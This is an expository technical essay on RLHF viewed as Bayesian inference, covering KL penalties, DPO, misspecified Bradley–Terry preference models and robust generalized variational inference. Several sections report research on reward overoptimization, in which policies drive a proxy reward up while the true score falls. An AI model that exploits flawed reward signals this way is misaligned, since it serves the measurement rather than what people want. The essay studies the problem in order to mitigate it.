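# Robust belief updating and RLHF: what generalized variational inference implies for training on unreliable human feedback

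## Bayes' rule as an optimization, and training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model towards responses with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Bayesian inference revises beliefs by starting from a probability distribution over possibilities and reweighting each one by how well it accounts for the evidence.

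Bayes' rule and RLHF have the same mathematical form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the starting model takes the place of the prior belief and the predicted score takes the place of the evidence. Statisticians have studied for decades how Bayesian inference goes wrong when its assumptions fail, and human feedback routinely violates assumptions because raters misread, disagree with one another and share blind spots. Generalized variational inference (GVI) is a recent reformulation of Bayes' rule for such cases, so it is a natural place to look for repairs to RLHF.

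### Two forms of Bayes' rule

Suppose a company hires a rater to compare chatbot answers. From experience, the manager thinks a new rater has an 80% chance of being careful and a 20% chance of being careless. Careful raters pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, and careless ones pick at random. The manager tests the new rater on a pair where the better answer is known, and the rater picks the worse one.

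The prior is the belief before the evidence, here an 80% chance that the rater is careful and a 20% chance that the rater is careless. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each possibility, here 0.1 for a careful rater and 0.5 for a careless one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, giving 0.08 and 0.10, and divides both by their sum, 0.18, so that the results add up to one. The resulting posterior is a 44% chance that the rater is careful and a 56% chance that the rater is careless.

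Given a prior p(θ) over an unknown θ and data x with likelihood p(x | θ), the posterior is p(θ) p(x | θ) / Z, where Z is the sum (or integral) of the numerator over all θ.

The same posterior also solves an optimization problem. This needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ)]

Here E_q means an average taken under q. The divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions, taken under the first. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two generally changes its value. The posterior is the distribution q, out of all possible distributions, that minimizes

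E_q[−log p(x | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is a loss. It is large when q puts weight on possibilities that made the data improbable. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior. Three candidate beliefs about the rater show the trade-off, in natural logarithms:

| Belief that the rater is careful | Expected loss | KL from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
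| 0% (certainly careless) | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 44% (the posterior) | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.71 |

Ignoring the evidence costs too much in loss, and jumping to the best-fitting explanation costs too much in penalty. No other belief gets below 1.71. The proof takes a few lines. Write out the KL divergence and gather the logarithms:

E_q[−log p(x | θ)] + KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log(p(θ) p(x | θ))]

The product p(θ) p(x | θ) is not yet a probability distribution, because it sums to Z. Dividing it by Z inside the logarithm, and subtracting log Z outside to compensate, completes a new KL divergence:

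= KL(q ‖ posterior) − log Z

The term log Z does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals the posterior. In the example, −log 0.18 is 1.71, which is the total in the last row. Each of the other two totals exceeds 1.71 by the divergence of that row's q from the posterior.

According to *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019), Csiszár and, independently, Donsker and Varadhan proved this in 1975, and Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988. It is now textbook material, appearing in *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) as a theorem named "Bayes Theorem as an Optimization Principle".

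Zellner interpreted the result in terms of information. He compared the information that goes into an update, from the prior and the likelihood, with the information that comes out. The shortfall equals KL(q ‖ posterior), so Bayes' rule is the only update that loses no information. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, object that this uniqueness comes from Zellner's choice of measure. On that measure, a belief concentrated more tightly around the truth than the posterior would still count as having lost information, which is not what most people mean by the word. Bayes' rule is optimal relative to the chosen prior and likelihood, but the theorem does not establish that either is accurate.

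Knoblauch and colleagues argue that using the posterior means accepting this objective, so the posterior is only as appropriate as the objective. Once the rule is written as a loss plus a penalty, either part can be replaced.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the standard one. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). The resulting reference model, π_ref, assigns a probability π_ref(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x.

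Next, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, and a rater picks one. The preference data includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but usually not how much better the chosen response was, or why.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to 1952. It supposes that every response has a single underlying reward r(x, y), and that

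P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, and a larger difference makes the choice more predictable. Only differences count, since adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

The reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces one number per response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimize the average of

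−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the negative log likelihood from Bayes' rule again, now for choices. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts.

In the last step developers adjust the language model, now called the policy and written π, to maximize

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with r the fitted reward. The penalty strength β sets the price of leaving the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the policy generates text in discrete steps, the objective is not differentiable, and developers typically optimize it with reinforcement learning.

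Commercial training has become more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty to restrain the policy.

For example, a prompt might ask how to sleep better. Response A suggests a fixed waking time and no late coffee, while response B is longer and promises a cure. If 75 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted reward for A exceeds that for B by log 3, or about 1.10, because the logistic function of log 3 is 0.75.

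Suppose the reference model produces A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.02. The best policy under the penalized objective reweights the reference model by the exponentiated reward, which multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1.10/β). With β = 1, that factor is 3, and A goes from half as likely as B to one and a half times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and B practically disappears. How far the same rater choices move the model therefore depends on β, which the developer picks.

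Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the formula for the best policy for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

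−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on every comparison is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β = 1 and training raises the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.015 and lowers that of B from 0.02 to 0.01. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the difference between their logs is log 3. The implied probability of choosing A is therefore 0.75, which matches the raters' choices, and the average loss falls to 0.56.

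Training on this pair stops there because the opposing labels balance. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each comparison has a weight proportional to the probability that the current policy gives to the opposite choice. The 75 labels for A now have weight 0.25 each and the 25 labels for B have weight 0.75 each, so both sides total 18.75. A label that contradicts the fitted scores therefore has three times the weight of one that agrees with them. This weighting is right if every label is an honest Bradley–Terry choice, but any misclicks among the 25 also get the larger weight.

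### Sampling error and misspecification

Even if Bradley–Terry were exactly right, a hundred raters would give only an estimate of the reward difference, because another hundred might split 71 to 29. The standard error of the fitted difference, its typical distance from the truth, is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and 0.023 with 10,000. This is sampling error, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows.

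Misspecification is a different problem, in which the true process that produced the data is not among those the model allows. If we add a third response, C, and the true reward differences are 1.10 between A and B and 1.10 between B and C, honest raters would choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75%, and A over C 90%. If a faulty interface then reverses one in ten choices when recording them, the recorded rates become 70%, 70% and 82%.

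No set of Bradley–Terry scores produces all three of those numbers. Scores that fit the two 70% rates imply 84% for A over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, maximum likelihood settles on a compromise, a difference of about 0.80 per step instead of 1.10. Statisticians call this the pseudo-true parameter, the value inference converges to when no parameter value is correct. Ten million comparisons would only shrink the standard error around 0.80, making the estimate look more trustworthy while it stays more than a quarter below 1.10.

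The three responses keep their order in this example, but that is not guaranteed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies a case in which the raters do follow Bradley–Terry, the labels are clean and the data are infinite, so there is no sampling error. A policy network with limited parameters cannot express every reward function, so DPO finds the nearest one it can, and "nearest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The trained policy can then reverse the raters' preferences or get a lower true reward than the model it started from.

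Korbak and colleagues distinguish one more kind of failure, in which the target distribution is right but training does not get close enough to it. Better optimization can help with this, but it cannot correct a wrong target and may well make the results worse by bringing the model closer to that target.

The damage from misspecification depends on whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong. In the optimization form of Bayes' rule, every observation adds a loss term, while the penalty for departing from the prior enters only once. The effect of a poor prior therefore usually fades as data accumulate, provided the likelihood is right and the prior did not rule out the truth. Knoblauch and colleagues warn, however, that with a fixed amount of data a bad enough prior can do unlimited harm. The effect of a wrong likelihood does not fade, because it introduces error with every observation.

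The classical remedy is to find out why the model fits badly and write a better one. Knoblauch and colleagues think that practitioners don't do this with large machine-learning models, and that it wouldn't be feasible. It looks even less feasible for preference data, because an accurate likelihood would have to describe the attention, tastes and errors of thousands of people on any topic a user might raise.

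RLHF also uses its estimate in the last training step to search for responses that score highly, and this search will find those whose scores are too high by mistake. Lambert distinguishes the result from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In RLHF, the policy does improve on the learned score, but the score "was never quite right". The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as decision-making under misspecification and lists designing objectives that withstand it among the field's most important open problems.

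Bayes' rule and maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry both take the likelihood as given. How should we update when our model of how the feedback arises is wrong?

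## What KL-regularized RLHF updates, and what it guarantees

The objective of KL-regularized RLHF has an exact solution. Of all possible policies, the one that maximizes E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses to the prompt x. The sleep example relied on this formula when it multiplied the odds of A against B by exp(1.10/β).

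The proof repeats the steps that led to Bayes' rule, with π_ref exp(r/β) in place of the prior times the likelihood. They give

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term on the right-hand side depends on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from π*.

Korbak and colleagues derive the same target by conditioning. If the reward r is never positive, exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a response is acceptable. For example, suppose r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. Bayes' rule with π_ref as the prior then gives the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. This distribution is π* with β = 1. A smaller β counts the same evidence more than once. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers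 had each judged the text inoffensive.

A real language model usually cannot represent π* exactly, so it is trained toward the closest policy it can reach. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the nearest one.

Without the penalty, there is no posterior to approximate, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and exhaustive exploration. They concede that developers might want only the best output for a task like translation, but argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. This is not a very strong argument for the penalty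 in particular, since a developer who wants varied answers could reward variety directly. Unreliable feedback is a better reason to avoid collapse, because the top response may have scored highest due to an error.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution (modelling) from the method of reaching it (inference). Exponentiating the reward is only one way to define a target. For a chatbot that must never swear, developers could multiply π_ref by 0 for every response that contains a swear word and by 1 for the rest. This removes the swearing and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. They could then train a model towards that target, or sample from the reference model and discard any response that contains a swear word. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of matching a model to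 a target distribution.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the argument to supervised fine-tuning and to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. An ideal in-context learner would average over all tasks that might have produced the examples, weighting each task by its posterior probability. Supervised fine-tuning can target π* itself if developers sample responses from the reference model and weight each by exp(r/β).

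Fan measures closeness to the target by KL(π* ‖ π), while Korbak and colleagues use KL(π ‖ π*). Both are zero at π*, so the choice matters only when the model cannot reach π*. The first penalizes a policy for missing responses that π* favors, and the second penalizes it for producing responses that π* makes improbable. Fan claims equivalence only for the targets and the form of the updates, and does not claim that practical algorithms reach π*. In experiments on Qwen3 models, different training methods made nearly identical updates when the sampled responses covered the target well, but their updates differed when coverage was poor.

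Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their account. It does not explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it offers little help in choosing β. It also takes the reward as given, although raters in two early RLHF projects agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

### A distribution over responses

The posterior in RLHF, π*, describes how often a model should give each response, whereas a posterior usually describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity. If π* gives a response probability 0.54, the model should give that response 54% of the time. The number is not the probability that people like that response best, and π* does not represent how sure the developers are about what people want.

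Suppose 8 of 10 raters prefer A to B. Maximum likelihood sets the reward difference at log 4, or 1.39, and would give the same estimate if 8,000 of 10,000 raters preferred A. The standard error is 0.79 in the first case and 0.025 in the second, but the policy objective uses only the estimate. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by four in both cases. With a standard normal prior on the reward difference, its most probable value would be about 0.90 after ten comparisons and 1.39 after ten thousand.

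The prior also works differently in RLHF than in Bayesian inference, where its influence fades as data accumulate. In RLHF, more comparisons make the reward more precise but not larger, and the developer fixes β, so the reference model has as much influence after a million comparisons as after a hundred. If π_ref produces a good answer a million times less often than a bad one, then at β = 1 the good answer needs a reward advantage of 13.8 for the trained model to produce both equally often. Under Bradley–Terry, that means all but one in a million raters prefer the good answer. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1.38 is enough, which corresponds to 80% of raters.

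RLHF also uses two likelihoods. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, where misspecification enters. In the policy step, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, with the fitted reward r held fixed. In the earlier example, a faulty interface shrank the fitted difference from 1.10 to 0.80, and the policy step would treat 0.80 as exact. The match with Bayes' rule therefore guarantees a coherent update on the reward that developers supply. Any protection against a wrong reward needs a further assumption about the error.

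### How far a bounded error can move the policy

The simplest such assumption is that the proxy reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most δ for every response. Let π̂ be the optimal policy for the proxy and π* the optimal policy for the true reward, with normalizing sums Ẑ and Z. Dividing one formula by the other gives

π̂(y | x) / π*(y | x) = exp((r̂ − r)/β) × Z/Ẑ

The first factor lies between exp(−δ/β) and exp(δ/β). Each term of Ẑ differs from the matching term of Z by a factor in this range, so Z/Ẑ lies in it too. The reward error therefore changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β).

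Take a prompt with two possible responses, π_ref = (0.7, 0.3) and proxy rewards of 0 and 1:

| β | Trained policy | Largest factor if δ = 0.1 | Largest factor if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.462, 0.538) | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | (0.240, 0.760) | 1.49 | 7.39 |
| 0.1 | (0.0001, 0.9999) | 7.39 | 22,026 |

Halving β squares the factor. With δ = 0.5, both true rewards might be 0.5, in which case the policy should not have moved. At β = 1, the error then cuts the probability of the first response from 0.70 to 0.46, a factor of about 1.5. At β = 0.1, the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.0001, a factor of about 6,600. The change comes closest to the full exp(2δ/β) when a response stays rare under both policies, its score is δ too high, and the scores of competing responses are δ too low.

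The same assumption limits how far the proxy's policy falls short of the best attainable penalized true reward. By the identity used to derive π*, this shortfall is exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π*). The log ratio of the two policies varies by at most 2δ/β across responses, so Hoeffding's lemma caps the shortfall at δ²/(2β). In the case of equal true rewards with β = 1, the shortfall is 0.122 and the cap is 0.125.

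Because the cap is quadratic in δ, making the reward model ten times as accurate lowers the cap by a factor of a hundred. Raising β also lowers the cap, but not all of that improvement is real, because the cap is relative to the best *penalized* policy. A heavy penalty keeps even that policy near the reference model, which lowers its true reward.

### Regret when training and feedback alternate

These bounds treat the proxy as fixed. In online RLHF, developers alternate between sampling responses, collecting feedback on them and updating the policy. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall over T rounds against the best penalized policy.

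Algorithms for such problems usually encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that KL-regularized training does not need this bonus. Their algorithm fits a preference model to all the feedback so far, adopts the policy that is optimal for that model, and gathers new feedback by comparing one response from this policy with one from the reference model. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, whether or not the raters follow Bradley–Terry.

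The proof uses a bound related to the one above. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. Every response that the reference model can produce therefore keeps a nonzero probability, which is why deliberate exploration is unnecessary. But the same factor multiplies the regret bound for general preferences, and it rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to 22,026 at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also assume that the true preference model is among the candidates, so their guarantee does not cover misspecification.

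Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They let ζ be the error that the best available reward function still makes on the prompt and response where it does worst. Up to a constant, their algorithm's regret is at most

(1/β) × [D log(NT/p) + Tζ²]

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, p is the probability that the guarantee fails, and D measures how much the algorithm still has to learn about new responses after seeing others. With ζ = 0 only the first term remains, which matches what was already known for a correct model class. Otherwise the second term grows in proportion to T, and the guaranteed average regret per round levels off near ζ²/β instead of falling to zero. This has the same form as the cap of δ²/(2β), and more feedback does nothing to reduce it.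 With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 it comes to 0.1, on rewards that run from 0 to 1.

Hong and colleagues assume that the learner observes numerical rewards instead of comparisons and that the noise has light tails. Their algorithm also needs to know ζ in advance or search over possible values. RLHF does not obviously meet these conditions, and they note that the KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. For tasks with several steps, the misspecification term grows with the cube of the number of steps.

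### What happens when a policy chases a wrong reward

A limit on the reward error that holds for every response is hard to justify for a language model, because nobody can check every response and training pushes the policy toward those with inflated scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this pressure in an experiment where they could compute the true reward. They replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized language models against each proxy.

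As training went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found simple curves for the gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is

d(a − b log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it is

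d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times as large. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

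Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty halted the policy earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

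The experiment's feedback is also more reliable than real feedback in some respects. The gold model labels every pair correctly and consistently, and the experiment includes no gap between what raters choose and what they want.

Later experiments have mostly agreed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, and finds that the curve has half the error of a quadratic fit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, which had been trained on the labels of a much larger judge. At all five penalty strengths they tried, zero and four from 0.001 to 0.1, the much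 larger judge's score eventually fell while the training score was high.

The choice of reference model also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference model and lowering the penalty strength to β/i in the i-th stage. If each stage converged, both procedures would have the same π*, because i successive updates with exp(r/β) multiply to exp(ir/β). Resets still did better, which the researchers attributed to the policy staying near the region where the previous stage had found the reward model reliable. The closed form describes only the policy that training should end at, so it leaves out the effect of the route taken, which matters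 in practice.

The formula explains a weakness seen in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. If a checker accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, the two have equal rewards, and π* keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference model. More generally, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty bounds how much a policy changes but not in which direction. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because training with a weaker penalty reached a better mix of accepted answers than the reference model had.

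### The penalty in current practice

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as typical of RLHF, and notes that implementations often spread it over the tokens of a response but add the reward only at the end. Researchers also still use the penalty to compare algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, varies its strength to trace how much reward an algorithm gains for a given divergence.

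But the KL penalty is no longer universal. Liu and colleagues omit it by default because they found it did not improve performance. With β = 0, the bound exp(2δ/β) becomes infinite, and the optimal policy is the collapsed one, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The training algorithm's limit on each update and the developer's decision about when to stop then restrict how far training moves toward that policy.

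## Generalized variational inference: which change guards against which error

Bayes' rule can be written as an optimization problem with a loss, a penalty and a set of distributions to search. Knoblauch and colleagues connect each of these to an assumption behind the standard posterior. The likelihood must be correct, meaning that some parameter value reproduces the process that generated the data. The prior must express the best available judgment about the unknown quantity. Computation must be unlimited, so that the exact posterior can be computed. They argue that the standard posterior is the only desirable belief if all three assumptions hold.

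Large machine-learning models violate the assumption about the prior as well as the one about the likelihood. In a Bayesian neural network, for example, practitioners usually give every weight an independent standard normal prior. This implies that one setting of the weights is the most probable, although many settings work equally well. It also implies that the weights in different layers are unrelated, although they depend heavily on one another. People use this prior because it makes the computation easy. Knoblauch and colleagues observe that such a prior has become a regularizer and no longer expresses anyone's belief. That description also fits the reference model in RLHF.

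### The Rule of Three

Knoblauch and colleagues set out their replacement for Bayes' rule in 2019 and published a journal version, *An Optimization-Centric View on Bayes' Rule*, in 2022. They start from three axioms:

- The posterior minimizes two criteria that do not interact, the expected loss on the data and the divergence from the prior, over some set of distributions.
- Adding a constant to the loss or to the divergence leaves the posterior unchanged.
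- Data or losses that carry different information lead to different posteriors.

If an elementary arithmetic operation combines the two criteria, it has to be addition. With multiplication or division, a constant added to the loss would change the answer, and subtraction would reward a posterior for leaving the prior. The result is the Rule of Three, under which the posterior is the distribution q in a set Π that minimizes

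E_q[Σ ℓ(θ, x_i)] + D(q ‖ p)

where ℓ is the loss, the sum runs over the observations, p is the prior and D is any divergence that is zero only when q equals p. The negative log likelihood, the KL divergence and the set of all distributions give back Bayes' rule. Generalized variational inference is the practical case in which Π is a family of distributions that a computer can search, such as the normal distributions.

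The central result is a modularity theorem. If the data, the prior and Π are fixed, making the posterior robust to a wrong likelihood requires changing the loss, and making it robust to a wrong prior while still estimating the same quantity requires changing the penalty.

This theorem shows where to make the change, but it does not identify a good loss or penalty, or bound the error that remains afterward. A badly chosen loss can do more harm than the log likelihood it replaces.

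A separate consistency result shows that, under mild conditions, the posterior collapses onto the parameter with the lowest expected loss as data accumulate, whatever the penalty. In the earlier example of a faulty interface that reversed one label in ten, the log loss led to an estimated reward difference of 0.80 per step, when the true difference was 1.10. A different penalty could change how quickly the estimate approaches 0.80 and how uncertain it is along the way, but the estimate would still end up at 0.80.

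### A wrong likelihood: changing the loss

To see where 0.80 comes from, let g be the distribution that really generates the data. With many observations, the average log loss approaches

E_g[−log p(x | θ)] = KL(g ‖ p(· | θ)) + a term that does not depend on θ

as Knoblauch (2019), in *Robust Deep Gaussian Processes*, spells out. Minimizing the log loss therefore means finding the member of the model family that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the family contains the truth, the minimum is zero and the parameter is the true one. If not, the minimizer is the pseudo-true parameter. Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods*, point out that the standard posterior still concentrates there, which often makes its predictions overconfident.

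The closest member in KL divergence can be a poor choice when a small part of the data comes from somewhere else. Statisticians describe this with a contamination model, in which a share 1 − ε of the data follows p(x | θ) for the parameter of interest and a share ε follows some other distribution. In the simple test case in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026), the highest contamination rate is 10%, so 90% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest come from one with mean 8. Fitting a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1 gives a pseudo-true mean of 0.8, although we wanted 0.

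The influence function shows how this happens by giving the effect of one more observation on the result, as a function of that observation's value. If 99 observations average 0, a hundredth observation at 8 moves the average to 0.08, and one at 800 moves it to 8. The influence has no limit. Knoblauch and colleagues find the same pattern for whole posteriors when they measure how far the extra observation moves the posterior. Unlimited influence makes sense if the likelihood is right, because an observation that was almost impossible under the current parameter is then very strong evidence against that parameter. If the likelihood is only a rough description, the same observation is more likely to be an accident.

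The repair is to minimize a different divergence between g and the model. The density power divergence with exponent γ > 0 leads to the loss

ℓ_γ(θ, x) = −(1/γ) p(x | θ)^γ + (1/(1 + γ)) ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+γ) dz

The integral depends on the parameter but not on the observation, and it stops the fit from gaining an advantage just by making the model's distribution narrower. As γ approaches zero, the loss becomes the log loss plus a constant, which the axioms allow us to ignore. (Knoblauch calls this the β-divergence and writes β − 1 for the exponent.)

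The gradient of the first term is the gradient of the log loss multiplied by p(x | θ)^γ, so each observation's weight is a power of its probability under the model. For a normal model with γ = 0.5, the influence of an observation grows until it lies about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, then shrinks toward zero. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. An observation 8 standard deviations from the mean has about one ten-millionth of the weight of one at the mean. In the test case, the best-fitting mean drops from 0.8 to about 0.00002.

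On clean data, the density power loss with γ = 0.5 needs about 19% more observations than the ordinary average to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with the same precision. It also gives little protection against contamination close to the good data. If we move the contaminating distribution from 8 to 1, the log loss gives a mean of 0.10 and the density power loss gives 0.088. A robust loss can only discount data that are improbable under the model, and bad data near the center look like good data. Robust losses on preference data have the same limit, since a flipped label on a close pair is not surprising.

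Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the repair with measurements of the nuclear response of rock, taken while drilling a well. The response changes abruptly between layers of rock, and the task is to detect these boundaries as the readings arrive. Readings within a layer are roughly normally distributed, except for outliers left by earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis while the rock formed. The standard Bayesian method reported false boundaries at some of these outliers. With a loss derived from the density power divergence, the method detected the real boundaries without the false ones.

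The statisticians got this result without describing earthquakes or tsunamis. Matsubara and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage of robust losses, because the analyst keeps the same model, changes only the loss used to score parameters, and doesn't need to know how the model is wrong. That is attractive for preference data, for which an accurate likelihood is unattainable. But Matsubara and colleagues also warn that every divergence has its own pathologies.

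Khribch and Alquier prove a bound on the error that remains, which the modularity theorem does not provide. Their method compares a parameter θ with a rival θ' through the likelihood ratio u = p(x | θ') / p(x | θ). The log loss would use log u, which has no upper limit. They use

(√u − 1) / (√u + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. When u is near 1, four times this quantity is close to log u, so ordinary observations count much as before, while a single outlier can contribute at most 1. The loss of θ is a soft maximum, over all rivals, of the average contrast. Baraud and Birgé had proposed a version with a true maximum in 2020 and called the result a rho-posterior, but it required a worst-case comparison across the whole parameter space for every parameter value, which made it impractical to compute. The penalty is still the KL divergence, so this is a pure change of loss.

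Their bound uses the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If enough prior probability lies near the best parameter, then with high probability the expected squared distance between the truth and the fitted model is at most 104 times the smallest squared distance any parameter achieves, plus terms that shrink roughly like log(n)/n for n observations.

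The factor of 104 makes the guarantee weak. If 1% of the data is contamination that does not overlap with the clean data, the first term can be as large as 0.52. At 2% it can exceed 1, and the bound no longer excludes anything. The method did much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. In a regression with 200 observations, 10% contamination raised the error measure from 0.07 to 0.14 for the new method and from near zero to over 2 for least squares and standard Bayes. On two real datasets (house prices and abalone) with corrupted training labels, the method performed about as well as Huber regression, an established robust technique.

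### A wrong prior: changing the penalty

For a wrong prior, Knoblauch and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a divergence that Rényi introduced in 1961:

D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/(α(α − 1)) × log E_q[(p(θ)/q(θ))^(1−α)]

With α between 0 and 1, the divergence uses an average that is less sensitive to extreme ratios of q to p. It approaches KL(q ‖ p) as α approaches 1.

They compared the two penalties on a mixture of normal distributions with only 50 observations, under a sensible prior and a bad one. Under the bad prior, the KL posterior's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to its error. With the Rényi penalty at α = 0.5, the stated uncertainty was reasonable under both priors. In a second experiment, on linear regression with the prior mean set at various distances from the truth, the Rényi posterior was again less sensitive to bad priors, and it was more conservative than the KL posterior under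 good ones.

For α below 1, the Rényi penalty is generally larger than the KL penalty, and it penalizes certainty in particular more heavily. Once a normal posterior is much narrower than a normal prior, halving its standard deviation again raises the KL penalty by about 0.69 and the Rényi penalty with α = 0.5 by about 1.39. The posterior therefore stays wider than under KL, which helps when a bad prior has shifted its center. These small simulations do not establish how the penalty behaves in a large model.

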